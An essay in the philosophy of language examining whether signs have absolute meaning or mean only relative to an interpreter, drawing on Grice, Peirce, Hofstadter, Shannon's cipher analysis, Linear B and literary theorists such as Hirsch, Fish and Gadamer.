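# Does meaning require an interpreter? The case against absolute meaning

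## What it means for meaning to depend on an interpreter

Words, maps, gauges and thoughts are about things other than themselves. Philosophers of language and mind disagree over where this aboutness comes from. On one view, at least some signs and thoughts have an absolute meaning, which they have whether or not anyone interprets them and which is the same for every interpreter. On the opposing view, nothing has a meaning in itself, and a mark, a signal or a state of mind means only what some interpreter takes it to mean. An interpreter is whoever or whatever assigns meanings to signs or attributes thoughts to a subject. It may be an actual person, an imagined ideal figure or a mechanism, and a claim plausible for one can be implausible for another.

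Suppose, for example, that a computer's memory holds two bytes (strings of eight binary digits), 01001000 and 01101001. In binary, these are the numbers 72 and 105. In ASCII, a standard code that pairs numbers with characters, 72 stands for "H" and 105 for "i", so a program that reads the bytes as text gets "Hi". A program that reads all sixteen digits as one binary number gets 72 × 256 + 105, or 18537. On a machine that puts the less significant byte first, it gets 105 × 256 + 72, or 26952.

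Nothing in the sixteen digits favours one of these rules over the others. Someone who knows that a chat program stored the bytes will read them as "Hi" and may well be right, but they are relying on a fact about the program. Does any reading belong to the bytes themselves, or only to the bytes together with a rule that someone or something applies to them?

### Aboutness, original and derived

The technical word for aboutness is intentionality, which has no special tie to intentions in the everyday sense. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives several examples: the name "Saul Kripke" is about a man, a belief about dreary weather is about the city of South Bend, a blue stripe on a map is about a river, and the needle of a gas gauge is about the fuel in the tank. "Zeus" also belongs on the list, because the name purports to be about something even though Zeus doesn't exist. This is part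 of what makes intentionality puzzling. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*), but a person can love Anna Karenina, who never existed.

A word's meaning includes more than its reference, which is what the word is about. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney and every creature with a kidney has a heart. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" then refer to the same animals, but they differ in meaning. This difference matters for belief, because John can be sure that all creatures with hearts have hearts without having an opinion on whether they have kidneys. States such as believing, wanting or intending that something be so are called propositional attitudes. Two people can have different attitudes to the same content, as when one fears that it will rain and the other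 hopes that it will.

The gas gauge seems to get its aboutness from the people who built it and read it. Philosophers therefore distinguish original intentionality, the aboutness a thing has in its own right, from derived intentionality, the aboutness it gets from someone's use or reading. Franz Brentano, who brought the topic into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states and only mental states have intentionality. Maps and gauges look like clear counterexamples, and Speaks thinks the best defence is to restrict the claim to original intentionality. Speaks also reports wide though far from universal agreement that language gets its aboutness in some way from the aboutness of minds.

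If that is so, the two bytes have at most a derived meaning. This leaves open whether that meaning comes from the writer's mind or the reader's, and whether the thoughts in that mind need an interpreter too. One can consistently hold that marks need a mind to give them meaning while thoughts have their content without an interpreter. The claim that nothing has a meaning in itself is stronger, because it covers thoughts too.

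### Finding a meaning and making it

A speaker can mean something different from what their sentence means. When asked about the weather at home, a resident of South Bend might answer that the city "is not exactly Hawaii". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning*, the sentence expresses only the trivial truth that South Bend and Hawaii are not identical. The speaker means that the weather in South Bend is much worse than Hawaii's.

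Paul Grice, a British philosopher, tried to explain the meaning of sentences by what speakers mean, and what speakers mean by what they intend. On his analysis a speaker means that *p* by an utterance if the speaker intends:

1. that the audience come to believe that *p*;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
3. that the audience come to believe that *p* because they recognise it.

This analysis includes an interpreter, but only as part of the speaker's plans, so the speaker has still meant something even if the audience mishears every word. The analysis has trouble with people who use language in private thought, because they have no audience to plan for.

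Metasemantics is the study of what makes a thing have the meaning it does, whichever kind of meaning is in question. The philosopher David Kaplan illustrated it with Pig Latin. A complete Pig Latin dictionary would include the fact that "ohsnay" means snow, but not the reason it does, which is a fact about the history or habits of the people who play the game.

How people find out a meaning is a separate question. Jean-François Champollion deciphered the Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s, but nobody thinks he gave them their meaning by doing so. Stokhof, in *Meaning, Interpretation and Semantics*, describes a traditional picture built on such cases, in which meaning comes first and interpretation recovers it. He finds the picture misleading, partly because of radical interpretation, the task of working out a wholly foreign speaker's meanings and attitudes from scratch. An interpreter who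 starts with no shared words or known beliefs has no ready-made meanings to look up. This makes meanings hard to find out, but to argue from it against absolute meaning, one must also show that there was no meaning to find.

### Meaning with one place or two

If meaning is absolute, it is a function of the sign alone, M(*s*). If it depends on an interpreter, it is a function of both the sign and the interpreter, M(*s*, *I*). The question of what *s* means is then incomplete unless we name an *I*, just as the question of whether Paris is to the left is incomplete without a point of view.

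The letter *s* has to stand for more than a shape. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and defenders of absolute meaning can accept this, because their claim is about a sign as it occurs in a particular language or with a particular history. Once *s* includes those facts, the dispute is over whether its meaning also depends on how someone interprets it.

The second place in M(*s*, *I*) can also turn out to make no difference. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter (1979) discusses the "jukebox" theory of meaning. Pressing A-5 on a jukebox plays a song that was already in the machine. On the jukebox theory, every message likewise only triggers a meaning that the reader's brain supplies. Hofstadter resists this conclusion with an analogy from physics. Physicists ascribe mass, unlike weight, to the object alone because it stays the same from planet to planet. If every intelligence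 in the universe drew the same meaning from a message, M(*s*, *I*) would have the same value for every *I*, and we could drop the *I* and ascribe the meaning to the message itself.

Length matters in Hofstadter's examples. Aliens who found a metal plaque engraved with two dots would learn almost nothing from it. If the plaque had rows of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots, they would very likely work out that each number is the sum of the two before it. Our two bytes are like the plaque with two dots. But a reader who treated a million bytes of English prose in ASCII as a list of unrelated numbers would leave much of their order unexplained.

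Hofstadter himself sees a weakness in this argument. If "intelligence" just means whatever gets the same meaning out of symbols as we do, intelligences agree by definition, and their agreement proves nothing. Absolute meaning also has to satisfy two conditions: it must not vary between readers, and the sign must have it even when there are no readers. Agreement among all readers shows only the first. The second requires treating meaning as a disposition, meaning how intelligent beings would respond to the sign if any came along.

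### Four claims in one sentence

"Meaning requires an interpreter" can express at least four claims.

| What meaning requires | The claim | An example |
|---|---|---|
| An actual interpreter | A sign means whatever each person who reads it takes it to mean, and has no further meaning. | One reader takes a horoscope as a warning and another takes it as good news. It has one meaning for each of them. |
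| An ideal interpreter | A sign means what an imagined interpreter, with all the permitted evidence and no mistakes in using it, would take it to mean. | Everyone at dinner misunderstands a guest's remark. It still means what the ideal interpreter would attribute to the guest. |
| A possible interpretation | A sign has a meaning as long as someone could interpret it, even if nobody does. | Hieroglyphs had a meaning in the centuries when nobody could read them. |
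| A mechanism that uses the sign | A sign has a meaning only because some system uses it to guide what the system does. | A beaver slaps the water with its tail and the other beavers dive. The splash means danger, though no beaver need reflect on it. |

Only the claim that meaning depends on actual interpreters rules out absolute meaning outright. If that claim is true, meaning varies from reader to reader, and a sign that no one reads has no meaning.

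Unlike a second reader, the ideal interpreter is a single fixed figure, so *I* is a constant and M(*s*, *I*) is a function of *s* alone. The figure doesn't have to exist. The American philosopher David Lewis, who imagined a "mighty knower" of all the physical facts, called talk of such a being "a way of dramatizing our problem", in a passage that Derek Ball (2017) quotes in *Semantics, Metasemantics, Aboutness*. Lewis's question was how the physical facts fix what a person believes and means, and he could ask it without mentioning a knower. A theory of this kind is compatible with absolute meaning, provided the ideal interpreter would arrive at a single answer.

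The hieroglyphs come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, which uses them to illustrate the thesis that data can have a meaning independently of anyone who receives them. The discovery of the Rosetta Stone, with its parallel Greek text, gave scholars access to the meaning without changing it. Here too absolute meaning survives, but the word "could" is ambiguous. If any interpretation counts, the two bytes mean "Hi", 18537, 26952 and endless other things, and so nothing in particular. If only a correct interpretation counts, something other than the possibility of interpretation must already make it correct. Accounts of the American philosopher Charles Peirce show how easily these claims are confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* gives his view as "a sign signifies only in being interpreted", which seems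 to require an actual interpretation, while in *The Sense of Grammar* it is enough that a sign can be correctly interpreted.

A beaver's splash means danger however any zoologist interprets it, and in that respect its meaning is absolute. The claim about mechanisms rules out a meaning that a mark would keep outside every system that uses it. Meaning can again depend on *I*, however, if we count the mechanism that uses a signal, or consumer, as an interpreter and two consumers use the same signal differently. For example, one routine may print our two bytes while another adds them to a bank balance.

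### Production and reception

Theories disagree about whether derived meaning comes from the production of an expression or its reception. Brian Ball (2022), in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, takes up the philosopher Ori Simchen's contrast between productivism and interpretationism. Productivism holds that the conditions under which someone produces an expression fix its content. Grice's theory is productivist, and Ball adds John Locke, for whom words stand for ideas in the mind of the person who uses them, and, as a notoriously extreme case, Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, whose words mean just what he chooses. Interpretationism holds that the conditions of reception fix the content, for instance whether an interpretation of the words makes good sense of the speaker's behaviour. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains meaning by biological function, gives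 both producers and consumers a role in determining content.

Suppose one machine writes the number 18537 to a file, and another, which uses the opposite byte order, reads it as 26952. If production fixes the meaning, the second machine has misread the file. If reception by that particular machine fixes it, the file means 26952 to that machine, which has not misread it. Someone who thinks reception fixes meaning, but appeals to an ideal interpreter, can still hold that the file means 18537, because an ideal interpreter would know how the file was produced.

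Under productivism, what a mark means depends on the mind of its producer, not its reader. An unopened letter means what its writer meant by it. If wind ripples sand into the shape of the word "Hi", the ripples mean nothing on Grice's theory, even if passers-by take them as a greeting.

Derek Ball doubts that the contrast marks a single dispute in his review of the book in which Simchen develops it. He finds two separable ideas in interpretationism. One is that meaning depends on the activity of interpretation, which one thinker does or could do to another. The other is that the right meanings for a person's words are those that make as many of the person's assertions and beliefs true as possible. Ball reads Lewis as accepting a view of the second kind without giving an essential role to any interpreter, actual or hypothetical.

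## The argument from signs that could mean anything

The two bytes in the computer's memory could be a greeting or a number, and nothing in their physical makeup settles which. People who deny absolute meaning often generalise from cases like this. Their argument has four premises:

1. The physical features of a sign do not fix what it means.
2. So something outside the sign must assign it a meaning.
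3. Only an interpreter can do that.
4. Different interpreters can assign different meanings, and none of them is privileged.

The conclusion is that a sign means something only for an interpreter. "Interpreter" here has to mean an actual reader or hearer. If it meant an ideal interpreter, premise 3 would be easier to accept, but premise 4 would fail, because a single ideal interpreter would have no rivals.

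### Peirce's three-part sign

The classic source for this way of thinking is Charles Peirce, who worked on a theory of signs from the 1860s until a few years before his death in 1914. Peirce held that signifying involves a sign, the object it is a sign of, and an interpretant, which is an effect of the sign that relates to the same object. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a molehill on a lawn is the sign, a mole is the object, and the interpretant is, roughly, someone's understanding that there is a mole about. Without the interpretant, the mole would still have made the molehill, but the molehill would not signify the mole.

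In his best-known definition, which *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes, Peirce wrote that a sign "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". The "somebody" sounds like premise 3. But when he defined the interpretant as an effect "upon a person" in a letter of 1908, he added that these words were "a sop to Cerberus", because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. (Cerberus is the dog that guards the underworld in Greek myth, and a sop is what one throws it to get past.)

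The broader conception appears in the dozens of definitions that Marty (1997) collected from Peirce's writings. One from 1902 defines a sign as something, A, that brings something else, B, into the same sort of correspondence with an object, C, as A has. B is the interpretant, and Peirce thought this definition no more referred to human thought than does the definition of a line as the path of a particle. B can be a thought or another sign, such as a French translation of an English sentence. Peirce also imagined a sunflower that, by turning towards the sun, became able to produce another sunflower that turned in the same way. He was willing to say that the first flower would represent the sun, although in that text he kept the word "sign" for cases with a mental interpretant.

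Peirce was less clear about whether the interpretant has to exist. In 1902 he wrote that a future interpretant is enough. In 1907 he wrote that if a sign has no interpreter, its interpretant is whatever the sign would bring about in an interpreter if there were one. But in another manuscript from about 1902, he wrote that a sign nobody ever understands can hardly count as a sign.

Peirce gives no support to premise 4. In 1909 he distinguished the dynamic interpretant, the interpretation a mind actually makes, from the final interpretant, the one every mind would reach if it considered the matter long enough. Suppose someone hears "I saw her duck under the table" and pictures a bird, when the speaker meant that a woman hid. The bird belongs to the listener's dynamic interpretant. A few questions would correct the mistake and bring the listener closer to the final interpretant. So a person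 can agree with Peirce that signifying requires a sign, an object and an interpretant, but still think that some interpretations are wrong.

Peirce's classification of signs also bears on premise 1. An icon, such as a portrait, signifies by resembling its object. An index, such as a weathercock, signifies through a physical connection, since the wind turns it. A symbol, such as the word "mole", signifies by convention or habit. Premise 1 is most plausible for symbols, because the shape and sound of "mole" have no connection with moles, but a portrait's physical features do much to determine whom it looks like. By 1903 Peirce had come to suspect that few if any signs are purely icons or indices. A map, for example, resembles a coastline, but its reader has to know which edge is north.

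### A cipher with every reading and a cipher with one

Ciphers let us count the readings of a text, so they are a good test of premises 1 and 2. In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key that is as long as the message, and they use it only once. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and the receiver subtracts it. If a result falls outside the range, they add or subtract 26.

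The ciphertext EQNVZ decrypts to HELLO with the key XMCKL. Counting from A = 0, the first letter is E minus X, or 4 − 23 = −19, and adding 26 gives 7, which is H. With the key TQURI, the same ciphertext decrypts to LATER. A reader who wants MOUSE can subtract it from EQNVZ to get the key that produces it, SCTDV. There are 26⁵, or 11,881,376, possible keys, and each produces a different five-letter string. Without the key, the ciphertext reveals only the message's length.

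A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another throughout, so that every E becomes a Q, for example. It has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, and one might expect it to allow just as much freedom. It doesn't, as the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Choosing one of 26! alphabets takes log₂ 26!, or about 88, yes-or-no choices, which are called bits. English, meanwhile, is redundant. A "u" nearly always follows a "q", so we could leave it out and lose nothing. A letter picked at random carries about 4.7 bits, but a letter of English text carries only about 1.5 on a common estimate, which leaves about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. Most wrong keys turn the ciphertext into gibberish, and the number of keys that still give plausible English after *n* letters is roughly

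2^(88 − 3.2*n*).

After 20 letters of a substitution cipher, about 17 million keys still give an English reading, though many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. The number falls to one after about 28 letters, which is the key's 88 bits divided by the 3.2 bits of redundancy in each letter. Beyond this length, which Shannon called the unicity distance, in effect only one English reading remains. The one-time pad never reaches such a point, because each new letter of ciphertext comes with 4.7 bits of new key and only 3.2 bits of redundancy.

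The figure of 28 is an estimate. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* derives a general formula by assuming that all keys are equally likely, and warns that the formula may be inaccurate for short texts. The course notes *Information Theory ma187s* (2005) arrive at about 22 letters. They use a redundancy of 2.7 bits and take into account that a 30-letter message contains only about 14 different letters, so much of the key never matters.

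More importantly, the calculation assumes that the message is in English and that the sender used a substitution cipher. If the message were a list of random serial numbers spelled in letters, it would have no redundancy, and no length of text would single out a reading. Premise 1 therefore still holds, because how often English speakers use each letter is not a physical feature of the ciphertext. Premise 2 also holds, but the outside information the codebreaker uses is a fact about how people write English, which the codebreaker can't choose.

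Decryption also only turns one string of letters into another. Once we have HELLO, we still need to know that English speakers use it as a greeting. If "left" had always meant right and "right" had always meant left, English would have almost the same letter statistics, and a codebreaker would recover the same words with the same confidence.

Even so, the slogan that a sign "could mean anything" is misleading for long texts. In *Against Confusion*, a reply to literary theorists, the artificial intelligence researcher Hobbs (1988) tried to read Milton's *Paradise Lost* as *Hamlet* by giving Milton's words new meanings. "Of" has to mean "who's", and "man's" has to mean "there". But "of" soon appears again where *Hamlet* has "unfold", so Hobbs needs a special rule for "of" after "fruit". Towards the end of the poem, each rule would be nearly as long as the poem itself. Such a rulebook works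 like a one-time pad. It produces *Hamlet* only because the reader has already put *Hamlet* into the rules, just as MOUSE was used to make the key SCTDV.

### The record in space

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter asked where meaning is located. One of his examples was a gramophone record sent into space. Suppose aliens find a recording of Bach with no instructions. Is the music in the record, or does it exist only once there is a player and a listener?

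Hofstadter divides what the aliens have to grasp into three layers. The frame message is whatever shows that the object is something to decode, such as the disc's regular and obviously artificial shape. The outer message is whatever in the pattern shows how to decode it, here the long spiral groove. A clever finder might work out from the groove that a needle should follow it at a steady speed. The inner message is what the sender wanted to get across, here the music and perhaps the feeling in it. Hofstadter argues that written instructions can't serve as the outer message, since the finder would first need to know how to read them. Instead, the finder has to notice a pattern and build a decoder that fits it.

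Hofstadter contrasts Bach with John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4*, a piece for twelve radios whose sounds depend partly on what is on the air. Aliens could build a perfect record player and still understand very little of a recording of Cage's piece, because its point depends on the musical culture around it. By Hofstadter's test of whether every intelligence would draw out the same meaning, a record contains most of the meaning of Bach's music but little of Cage's.

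This works better for a message's structure than for what the message is about. Bach's music has repetitions and symmetries that the aliens could check their decoder against. The records on NASA's two Voyager spacecraft also carry spoken greetings in 55 languages, but a working player would give the aliens only the sounds. They might recognize them as speech, but nothing in the sound of "hello" connects it with greeting.

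### Writing that nobody could read

Linear B is a script found on clay tablets from Crete and mainland Greece. It went out of use around 1200 BC, and nobody could read it when the archaeologist Arthur Evans dug up a large collection of the tablets at Knossos in 1900. Evans believed the script recorded a Cretan language unrelated to Greek. In 1952 Michael Ventris, an English architect, worked out that the language was an early form of Greek.

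The next year, a tablet that Ventris had not seen provided a check on his values for the signs. A clerk at Pylos had drawn vessels on it beside their names. With Ventris's values, the word beside a three-legged cauldron read "ti-ri-po-de", or tripods. The words beside the jars read as "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles", which matched the drawings.

If only present readers can assign a meaning, the Linear B tablets had none for about three thousand years. That makes it hard to say what Evans was wrong about, or why Ventris's readings matched drawings he didn't know of. The obvious explanation is that the tablets already meant something, because the clerks who wrote them used the signs in a regular way.

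A defender of premise 3 can answer that the clerks were interpreters too. This is reasonable, but it gives up most of what the argument was meant to show, because the interpreters who count have been dead for more than three thousand years and no later reader can change what they wrote. Linear B, like the hieroglyphs, doesn't settle whether a text could have a meaning if nobody had ever used its script.

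### A poem left by the waves

In *Against Theory*, Knapp and Michaels (1982) imagine someone walking on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below it. The walker can attribute the poem to some agent, such as the living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or to erosion and chance. Knapp and Michaels hold that marks made by chance only resemble words. If a submarine then surfaces and scientists on its deck cheer because their experiment has worked, the walker has found an author, and the marks count as language again. Knapp and Michaels conclude that what a text means is simply what its author intended.

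Pettersson traces the example to the critic P. D. Juhl, who in 1980 discussed texts that a monkey types by accident or that erosion produces on a rock. Critics have since applied it to chatbots. The example supports premise 3 less than it may seem to, because Knapp and Michaels, like Grice, hold that marks get their meaning from the author's mind, not the reader's.

Hobbs has the opposite intuition. He thinks the marks are words and do mean something, because otherwise the event wouldn't be remarkable. He puts little weight on either intuition, since each comes from a theory, and turns to everyday cases. The *New York Times* once printed that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried a message in the form of a "plague", when the writer meant "plaque". Presumably nobody intended this, yet readers have to understand the sentence to find it funny. Someone who types 1129.35 − 959.47 into a pocket calculator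 gets 169.88. Neither the user nor the manufacturer had this number in mind, but the user can put it on a tax return and become legally responsible for it. In Japanese linked verse, one poet writes a stanza and the next poet's stanza often forces a new reading of it, which may surprise the first poet. Hobbs thinks that such a stanza has two meanings and that the poem needs both.

These cases show that a text's meaning can differ from what its writer had in mind when writing it, but not that a text could have a meaning if nobody ever intended anything. "Plague" can be funny in a newspaper because English speakers have long used the word intentionally for a disease. The calculator's designers intended it to display the right answer to any sum a user entered, and that general intention covers sums they never thought of.

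Hobbs considers another reading of Knapp and Michaels, in which readers must imagine an author to interpret anything. He objects that "intentional" would then mean no more than "interpretable", and their thesis would be trivial. Michaels defended the thesis again in a December 2025 essay, and Bewes replied in *What if?* that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. Bewes also has a worry much like Hobbs's. Some of Michaels's allies count a work's own purposiveness as intention, even if it was never an event in the author's mind, and Bewes would happily accept an intentionalism that broad.

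### Intention, convention and Humpty Dumpty

The usual reply to premise 3 is that a writer's intention or a community's convention assigns the meaning, so a reader only has to discover it. Grice's analysis of speaker's meaning is the best-known version of the appeal to intention. Its third condition is that the audience's belief should come from recognising the speaker's intention. Grice defended this condition in "Meaning" (1957) by comparing two ways of informing Mr X that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X: showing him a photograph and drawing him a picture.

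The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it on the floor, so its effect doesn't depend on anyone's intention. A drawing would give him little evidence unless he realised that the person who drew it wanted him to believe something. Grice held that the person who draws the picture means something by it, while the person who shows the photograph does not.

If intention were all that mattered, people could mean anything by any word. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you!" to Alice and then explains that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". Grice's analysis can explain why he fails to mean this the first time. He would have to intend Alice to recognise what he has in mind, and people can't normally intend what they think is impossible. Humpty Dumpty knows that Alice can't work it out, because he says that of course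 she doesn't know until he tells her. After he explains, he can mean a knock-down argument by "glory" when he talks to her, but the word still won't mean that in English.

Words, then, need conventions to have meanings. David Lewis defines a convention, roughly, as a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to. Under a convention, writers can be mistaken about what they have written, as the *New York Times* was. The critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued similarly about poetry in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946). They held that if a poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what he set out to do. If he failed, a critic has to look outside the poem for evidence of an intention that never took effect in it.

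One can object that a community is only a large number of interpreters. The objection has some force, because a word's conventional meaning depends partly on how hearers understand it, and a language nobody had ever understood would have no conventions. Premise 3 is then true in the sense that words need a community of people who use and understand them. But in that sense it gives no authority to the individual reader, who can be wrong about the language just as the writer can. Other philosophers reject premise 3 altogether because they think a biological function can give a signal its meaning.

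### From arbitrary to relative

A sign's meaning is arbitrary if the sign could have meant something else had people used it differently. Its meaning is relative to interpreters if the sign, used exactly as people do use it, means different things to different readers and has no meaning beyond those. A meaning can be arbitrary without being relative to interpreters. For example, the choice to drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France is arbitrary, but a French visitor who thinks the rule in Britain is "keep right" is still mistaken, because there is no separate rule for French visitors.

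Premises 1 and 2 establish at most that meaning is arbitrary. Premise 3 adds that interpreters are responsible for it, but they could have settled it long ago. The conclusion also requires premise 4, that interpreters can assign different meanings and that none of them is privileged. Hardly anyone denies the first claim. The argument depends on the second, which will be rejected by anyone who thinks that an author, a convention or Peirce's final interpretant determines the right reading.

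Hobbs makes a similar point, using a version of the two-place function M(*s*, *I*) in which a set of beliefs replaces the interpreter. Once we fix both the text and the beliefs, the interpretation is determinate. He compares the quarrel among literary theorists to one about multiplication in which both sides overlook the second number. One side calls multiplication indeterminate because the product of 2 is 4 in the context of 2 and 10 in the context of 5, while the other insists that the product of 2 is always 4. Whether some beliefs deserve a special status is a separate question. The beliefs don't have to be those of any actual person, and can be the ones that an author expected an audience to have.

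When Hobbs first read the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 68, "Thus is his cheek the map of days outworn", he pictured an old man with wrinkles like the roads on a map. He later learned from the footnotes that "map" meant a symbol and "days outworn" meant ancient times, so the line describes a face of classical beauty. Each reading follows from a different set of beliefs, the first modern and the second Elizabethan. We would need a reason to think the Elizabethan beliefs are no more appropriate for reading Shakespeare before concluding that the line has no meaning beyond what it meant to Hobbs as a first-time reader and what it means to the editor.

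## Meaning relative to each actual interpreter

Interpreter relativism is the view that the same sign means different things to different actual interpreters and has no meaning beyond these. Hobbs first took Sonnet 68 to describe a wrinkled old man, and later decided that he had misread it. An interpreter relativist would say that his first reading was not a misreading.

The argument about signs that could mean anything included no support for its fourth premise, that no interpreter is privileged. Literary theorists, constructivists and philosophers of language have offered support for it, though few of them accept interpreter relativism in such a bare form.

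### The reader's situation

In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that readers always bring expectations to a text. They get these from their language, upbringing and period, and couldn't begin to understand the text without them. Gadamer called these expectations prejudices, but he didn't mean that they are bad. He used the word horizon for what a person can see from their own position. Readers can't leave their own horizon and enter the author's, so understanding has to be a fusion of the two. One of his models is a judge who applies an old statute to a case that its drafters never imagined. The judge understands the statute by working out what it requires now.

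If Gadamer is right, people in different periods will understand the same text differently. He did not conclude that any reading is as good as any other, because he thought readers who are open to a text can discover that their expectations were wrong. The American literary critic E. D. Hirsch still considered the view relativist, and argued against it that a text's meaning is fixed.

In *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976), Hirsch distinguishes a text's meaning from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to something beyond the text, such as another mind, a later period or a different set of values. Significance changes constantly, and Hirsch thinks relativists wrongly conclude from this that meaning changes too. He compares a text with an inkwell that we recognise as the one we saw yesterday, although its surroundings are different, and argues that we couldn't know any object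 if we couldn't separate it from its context.

For Hirsch, the fixed meaning of a text is what its author meant. He grants that readers can construe many meanings from the same text, and he treats the author's meaning as a standard they choose for ethical reasons. He thinks readers should try to recover that meaning and that they can succeed. So Hirsch agrees with the relativist that the marks on the page don't determine their own meaning, but he gives the author's meaning a special status that the relativist denies.

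Stanley Fish, another American critic, denies that there is anything fixed to recover. Stopel notes in *The formalist roots of Stanley Fish's and E. D. Hirsch's hermeneutics* that Fish began a 1980 book by rejecting Hirsch's idea of a text that stays the same from one moment to the next. Fish had already argued in *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976) that a text's formal patterns don't exist independently of the reader's experience. In a later lecture, he supports this with a story from his own teaching.

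In 1971 Fish left a reading assignment on the blackboard, a column of six surnames belonging to linguists and a literary critic. He drew a frame around it, wrote "p. 43" at the top and told his next class, who were studying seventeenth-century religious verse, that it was a poem. The students interpreted it at once. They read "Jacobs" as Jacob's ladder to heaven, "Rosenbaum" (German for rose tree) as the Virgin Mary and "Thorne" as the crown of thorns. Fish had written "Ohman (?)" because he couldn't remember how to spell Ohmann, and the students took it as "omen", "Oh Man" and "amen". They found these poetic features only after he had told them the list was a poem.

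The story is good evidence that expectations guide reading, but weaker evidence that the list had no meaning apart from its readers. It is funny because we know that the list was an assignment, and Fish explains what the question mark was for. The students also couldn't interpret "Hayes". Fish admits this is "not without consequence" but then sets it aside.

### The meaning in someone else's head

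Ernst von Glasersfeld, who developed a theory of knowledge called radical constructivism, thought that no reader could apply a standard like Hirsch's. *On the Concept of Interpretation* (1983) describes an author who associates a meaning, *M*, with a text, and a reader who constructs a meaning, *Y*, from the same text. Because *M* is in the author's head and *Y* is in the reader's, nobody can compare them to tell whether they match.

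Readers can find out only whether *Y* fits, meaning that it hasn't yet clashed with anything the author says or does. Someone who learns that a mermaid has a woman's head and torso and a fish's tail might imagine a creature that also has legs, and talk about mermaids for years before a picture reveals the difference. Such clashes are at least possible in conversation. For example, a child who slams the door when told to shut it gets a scolding and tries something else. But the reader of a novel usually can't question the author, and the author's letters and the critics' essays are only more texts to interpret.

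From this von Glasersfeld concludes that there is "an inevitable indeterminacy about the correctness of anyone's interpretation", and that the search for *the* interpretation of a literary text is futile. If "indeterminacy" means only that readers can't determine whether they are right, this follows from his premises, but it isn't relativism. The stronger claim, that there is no fact about who is right, doesn't follow. If you and a stranger each think of a number and never tell anyone, nobody will ever know whether you chose the same one, but either you did or you didn't. Von Glasersfeld begins by supposing that *M* and *Y* both exist, so his argument gives him no reason to deny that they either match or differ.

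Hirsch had dealt with this step in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He admitted that he could never be certain what another person meant, because he couldn't get inside their head to compare meanings. But he called it a logical mistake to confuse this lack of certainty with an inability to understand them.

In *A Critique of Hirsch's Validity*, the philosopher Gary Madison argues that if we can never know that we have reached the author's meaning, it plays no part in our experience, and talk of it is empty. He adds that it doesn't help to call an interpretation probably right, because we can't make sense of approaching something if the thing itself makes no sense. He concludes that a true interpretation is simply one that the community of interpreters generally accepts.

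If we add the principle that nothing exists beyond what we could verify, the argument does reach a conclusion about what exists. But authors usually know what they meant, so *M* plays a part in someone's experience. At most, the principle implies that there is no fact about whether *M* and *Y* match, and then there is also no fact about whether two scholars who accept "the same" interpretation have the same thing in mind. Von Glasersfeld makes a similar point about consensus, which in his view requires only that people's interpretations don't visibly clash. Madison therefore can't count on the community to share a single interpretation. He describes a text's meaning as the ideal goal of the whole process of interpretation, which no one reader's interpretation can settle, so he isn't defending interpreter relativism.

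Another way to repair the step is to start from von Glasersfeld's view that people build meanings out of their own experience, and add that meanings built from different experiences are never exactly the same. This would be a claim about what exists, but it would imply that every reader gets the author's meaning at least slightly wrong, which contradicts the claim that there is nothing to get wrong.

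### One remark with many contents

Philosophers generally agree that what a sentence expresses can depend on who utters it. "I am wearing red shoes today" is about Caitlin when Caitlin says it and about Jodie when Jodie does. Content relativists hold that what a single utterance expresses can also depend on the interpreter's situation. Herman Cappelen defends this view in "Content Relativism and Semantic Blindness", in García-Carpintero and Kölbel's collection *Relative Truth* (2008).

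One of his examples, which he developed with Ernie Lepore, is a man's account of his evening. At about 11 p.m. the man put on a white shirt, a blue suit, dark socks and his brown Bruno Magli shoes. He then took a limousine through heavy traffic to the airport and just caught the midnight flight to Chicago. Cappelen thinks that all of the following reports can be literally true:

- He said that he was wearing shoes when he went to the airport.
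- He said that he was stuck in traffic on the way.
- He said that he put on some really fancy shoes.

These are different propositions, so the man asserted several things with one utterance. At most one of them is the semantic content, the proposition the sentence itself expresses on that occasion.

Suppose the man is heard by a detective looking for someone in a white shirt and a nervous traveller who wants to know when to leave for the airport. They take different things from his account. On the weak version of content relativism, the man asserted the same propositions relative to both listeners, and only their salience differs. On the strong version, what he asserted differs too. Perhaps, relative to a listener who knows the brand of his shoes, he said that they were fancy, but not relative to one who has never heard of it. Cappelen believes the strong version but mostly relies on the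 weak one, because it is easier to establish.

Only the strong version makes content itself relative to interpreters, and even that version doesn't let them decide what a remark means. Cappelen allows that interpreters and speakers can both be mistaken about what was said. He later argued for the view using instructions, orders and laws, which are similar to Gadamer's example of the judge. *Cappelen, Content Relativism, and the "Creative Interpreter"* (2013) finds problems in that argument and suggests repairs.

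### Whether a reader can be wrong

Suppose the label on a bottle reads "Take no more than two tablets", and a patient in a hurry takes it to mean at least two. According to interpreter relativism in its bare form, the patient hasn't misread the label, because it meant "at least two" to them and "at most two" to the pharmacist. If the patient looks again and sees the "no", they haven't corrected a mistake. The label has acquired a new meaning for them. This is hard to believe, and it makes it unclear why anyone would reread a label to check their understanding.

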